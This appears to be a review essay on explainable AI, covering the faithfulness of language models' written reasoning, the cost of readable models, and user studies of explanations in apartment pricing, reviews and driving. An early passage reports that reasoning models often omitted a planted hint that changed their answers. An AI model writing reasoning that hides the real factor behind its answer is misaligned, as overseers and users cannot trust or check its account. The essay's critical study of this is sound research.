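A language model can write out reasoning without a new kind of network. It writes intermediate steps, which become part of its input, and then writes the answer. The steps can influence the answer, just as a driving VLA's reasons can influence its path. Writing them often makes answers more accurate, but the extra text takes time and computation.

The text can still leave out important factors. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Because only the hint changed, the experiment gives good evidence that it influenced the answer. The models are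 now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

Barbiero and colleagues applied their own test to Qwen2.5, another language model, and got scores above 0.8, where 1 is the worst result. They conclude that the prediction was largely independent of the written reasoning. That conclusion may be too strong, because the test measures the effects of tiny changes and, like a gradient, can miss the effect of removing the text altogether. Editing the text, as Manalu and colleagues did with driving models, would be a more direct test.

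For some tasks, people may care more about whether they can check a model's reasoning than whether it is faithful. If every step of a maths solution is valid, the answer is right, however the model found it. But faithfulness matters when a model explains why it refused a loan, because a list of sensible reasons could leave out the one that mattered.

Training a model to give reasoning that people can check may reduce its accuracy. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. People also found the solutions easier to check, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. Foutter and colleagues' reward for consistent reasons similarly reduced performance in driving. In both cases, the loss came from training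 the model to write its reasons in a particular way, not from having it write them out.

### Comparing the costs

| Approach | What a person can read | Evidence that it affects the output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Complete circuits for small tasks | Removing a circuit damages the task, but the circuit may work differently in the full model | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
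| Concept stage with a residual | The named concepts' share of each token's score | Changing a concept usually changes the text | An unreadable remainder, and probably a modest loss of performance |
| Written reasoning | An account in ordinary language | Varies by model and task, and real factors can be missing | Extra text, and some accuracy if training also rewards checkability |

We can estimate how much sparse weights reduce performance from the curve that Guide Labs measured for ordinary language models. Suppose a sparse model needs 100 times as much computation as a dense model to perform equally well. Given the same computation, it would perform like a dense model trained with a hundredth of that amount, and its loss would be higher by a factor of 100^0.060 = 1.32. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the factor is 1.51. So if the dense model had a loss of 3.0, the sparse model's would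 be about 4.0 to 4.5. This is only a rough estimate, because the curve comes from web text and the sparse models learned from Python code.

By the same measure, Barbiero and colleagues' concept-only model did even worse. Its tenfold increase in perplexity adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the loss, but the model also used far fewer concepts (623) than Steerling-8B. With either method, making every factor in a language model readable currently causes a very large loss of performance. Methods that lose less performance do so because they leave most of the model as an ordinary network.

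## Do displayed factors help the people who see them?

A developer who gives up some performance to make a model's factors readable expects people to benefit from reading them. Studies of whether people benefit often mix four outcomes that DARPA's plan listed separately.

| Outcome | Example in a car |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A passenger finds the captions clear and reassuring |
| Understanding | A passenger can tell when the car will brake |
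| Appropriate reliance | A driver lets the car brake for a pedestrian but not for a shadow |
| Joint performance | The driver and car together have fewer collisions |

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 user studies, sorted the studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of person and system. Displaying factors can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

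### A model that people could predict but not correct

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the braking model, was a weighted sum. Some saw the model's predictions and its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in people's estimates came from the display.

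In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of a simple two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. Following them more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than people's adjusted estimates.

The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. It added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms, which anyone who saw the coefficients could have worked out. The more surprising result was that people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

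In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's, and seeing the coefficients no longer affected how well they corrected the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. To test this, they warned some of 800 new participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among those who got no warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't. The warning removed any significant difference between the two groups.

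The coefficients were a completely faithful explanation. They helped people understand the model, but not rely on it more appropriately.

### Explanations that make people agree

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in earlier studies which reported that explanations improved decisions, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI, even a bad explanation, will raise their accuracy.

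Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

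On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either alone, at 89%. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which wasn't a significant difference. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either, compared with showing just the answer and confidence.

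The average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, because they accepted its wrong answers more often (overreliance). Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

Human-chosen highlights led to no higher accuracy than highlights from LIME, but people liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version with them rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. Researchers who measured only satisfaction would have recommended the highlights.

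Written reasoning can have a similar effect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into a model's reasoning and asked people whether they noticed them. Trust mostly followed whether people agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and people who reported more trust detected fewer errors. The second finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that trust caused people to miss the errors.

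### No clear winner among displays

Researchers at Oregon State University studied explanations of game-playing AI under DARPA's programme. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people without AI training watch a system decide which part of a map to attack. Participants saw heat maps, bars showing the rewards the system expected from each action, both, or neither. They tried to predict each of 14 decisions and then described how they thought the system worked.

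Only people who saw both the reward bars and the heat maps described the system significantly better than those who saw neither. The reward bars were more useful than the heat maps for predicting the next move. But in every group, accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice.

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how the team next built a system that planned by searching through possible futures and displayed the search. In a study of 22 people, those who saw this system made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, while those who saw a system without such a search made 20.

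The team then gave people a procedure for using the explanations, adapted from the after-action reviews that the US Army devised in the 1970s. People say what they think should happen next, watch what does happen, and explain why it happened, both before and after seeing the system's explanation. Compared with people who had the same explanations but no procedure, those who followed it found more of the flaws in the system's reasoning, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

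Asking people to commit to a judgement first may have helped. The same step came before the improvement in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment. But neither team tested that step separately, so other changes could be responsible.

### What the studies show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary), but 0.23 worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, which also varied in their tasks and systems.

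*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolated the effect of explanations by comparing people who had AI help with explanations to people who had AI help without them. Across 7,706 participants in classification tasks, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where the standard deviation was about 5 or 6 percentage points, an improvement of that size would be roughly half a percentage point.

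Even this estimate may be too high, because the improvement was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Haag found no significant difference between attributions (such as heat maps), similar examples, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the output.

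Explanations might still teach people something they could use later. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) tested this with 1,200 people who identified species in images. The AI's predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations made no significant difference. People also did no better on their own after working with the AI.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026). *AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers about generative AI. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. But the baseline was people without AI, so the systems that gave explanations may have been more capable or suited to easier tasks. Vaccaro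 and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and it doesn't contradict Haag's, which comes from a more direct comparison.

### Explanations in cars

A driver or passenger has much less time to study an explanation than someone pricing apartments. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some drivers heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

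Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason for the car's action, and they drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, so a carmaker that chose its messages by driver satisfaction would have rejected the safest one.

These messages were accurate. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of wrong explanations. They showed 232 people 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated automated car. Every participant watched nine scenes in three versions. The explanation was correct in one version, gave the wrong reason for the car's action in another, and misstated both the action and the reason in the third. The car drove identically and lawfully in all three.

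Wrong explanations lowered people's comfort, satisfaction and willingness to rely on the car, as well as their ratings of the driving itself. Kaufman's dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), reports that average confidence in the car's driving ability fell from 5.16 with correct explanations to 3.68 when the reason was wrong and 2.84 when both parts of the explanation were wrong.

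The loss of confidence in this experiment was unjustified, because the car drove well. On a real road it might be sensible, since a car that names the wrong object may have failed to detect the right one. People could recognise the errors because they could see the road. Seeing the road would not help them recognise the false caption "braking for pedestrian" in the dashboard-light example, because a pedestrian really is in view. Passengers may therefore give a car lower ratings for obvious mistakes but not for unfaithful explanations that sound right.

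More recent trials have tested how much a car should tell people, and when. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) randomly assigned 206 licensed drivers to an interface with more or less information. The drivers chose actions in motorway and suburban scenes, then rated their confidence, comfort and trust. *When2Talk* (2026) studied whether a car should speak at once, wait, or stay silent. After each event, participants rated whether the car's decision was appropriate, interrupted them, deserved trust and helped them understand what had happened. These ratings help designers make a car less annoying, but someone could rate a car highly on every measure and still not notice its mistakes.

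### When an explanation is cheap to check

An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking the answer much easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this with mazes. An AI proposed an exit, and some people saw its path highlighted on the maze, while others saw a list of directions such as "left, left, up". It takes more effort to follow a list of directions than to see whether a highlighted path crosses a wall, so people given the list have more reason to accept the answer unchecked.

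Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and each mistake costs the user 50 cents. Checking an answer then saves 10 cents on average. A user who values the effort of checking at 15 cents will reasonably accept the answer unchecked, while one who values it at 3 cents will check. In this example, users over-rely on the AI because checking takes too much effort, so a clearer display can reduce overreliance by making answers easier to check, but a more persuasive explanation that is no easier to check would not help.

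A driver can easily check the message "Obstacle ahead" by looking at the road. Seeing an obstacle confirms that braking is a good idea, but not that the car is braking because of the obstacle.

Long reasoning traces are at the other extreme. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in a language model's reasoning found the text too long, repetitive and hard to follow, especially when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some resorted to searching the web to check individual steps, which a driver couldn't do while the car approached a crosswalk.

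People also need a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis, grouped by whether participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI gave explanations but participants got no such feedback, people working with the AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range included zero.

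This is weaker evidence for explanations than it first appears. No experiment in the collection varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations. The pattern could also arise without explanations contributing anything. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants got immediate feedback and did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone, but they did just as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation.

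Feedback is also hard to provide in some settings where people most want explanations. For example, a loan officer who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

### Did the studies test the wrong explanations?

Defenders of explainable AI can reply that many of these experiments used unfaithful explanations, or tested people without relevant expertise on artificial tasks. The first objection has some merit, because LIME only approximates a model, and the human-written arguments and highlights in Bansal and colleagues' study gave reasons for an answer, not the factors behind the AI's output. Haag couldn't compare valid explanations with invalid ones across studies, because most studies didn't report how valid their explanations were.

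*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) supports the defenders more directly. People used an AI to answer questions about activities in videos. The AI's answers alone didn't significantly improve their speed or accuracy, but answers with accurate explanations did. Inaccurate explanations were worse than none. Even an accurate explanation isn't always enough. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, people with an exactly faithful explanation still missed a $700,000 fault.

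The evidence on expertise is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. *AutoAnalysis* found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, but that result is about AI help in general and doesn't establish that experts gain more from explanations. The objection matters less for passengers, because most of them are not experts.

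The defenders' strongest point is that most of these experiments tested people making one decision after another, whereas engineers use explanations to find faults in a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this themselves when they read the coefficients, noticed that the model placed too much value on bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit the fault. The coefficients made it easy for them to find where the model would fail, even though seeing the same coefficients made participants worse at correcting it. Oregon State's results with after-action reviews also suggest that people can use explanations to find faults if they have time and a procedure to follow.

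### A cost that model accuracy doesn't show

In the apartment experiments, displaying the model's coefficients left every prediction unchanged, so a comparison of model accuracy would show no loss. But the display made people's estimates worse on the unusual apartments. For a system that advises people, the trade-off therefore has to include how they use the advice.

Suppose a driver supervises a car that proposes to brake or continue, and exactly one choice is right each time. Adding explanations makes the driver accept more of the car's proposals, good and bad. The table shows how often the final decision would be right.

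| Display | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Right decisions if the car is right 84% of the time | Right decisions if the car is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 50% | 83.6% | 78.0% |
| Explanation | 95% | 75% | 83.8% | 74.0% |

When the car is right 84% of the time, the explanation seems harmless because the driver accepts enough extra good proposals to make up for the extra bad ones. If the car is right only 70% of the time, perhaps because it is snowing, the same explanation lowers the share of right decisions by 4 percentage points, a problem that a trial in good weather would not reveal.

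A readable model that is slightly less accurate than a black box could still lead to better decisions if people caught enough of its mistakes. Passengers in a fully driverless car, however, can't correct the car's decisions, so an explanation can affect their comfort and willingness to use the car, but it can't make the current journey safer.
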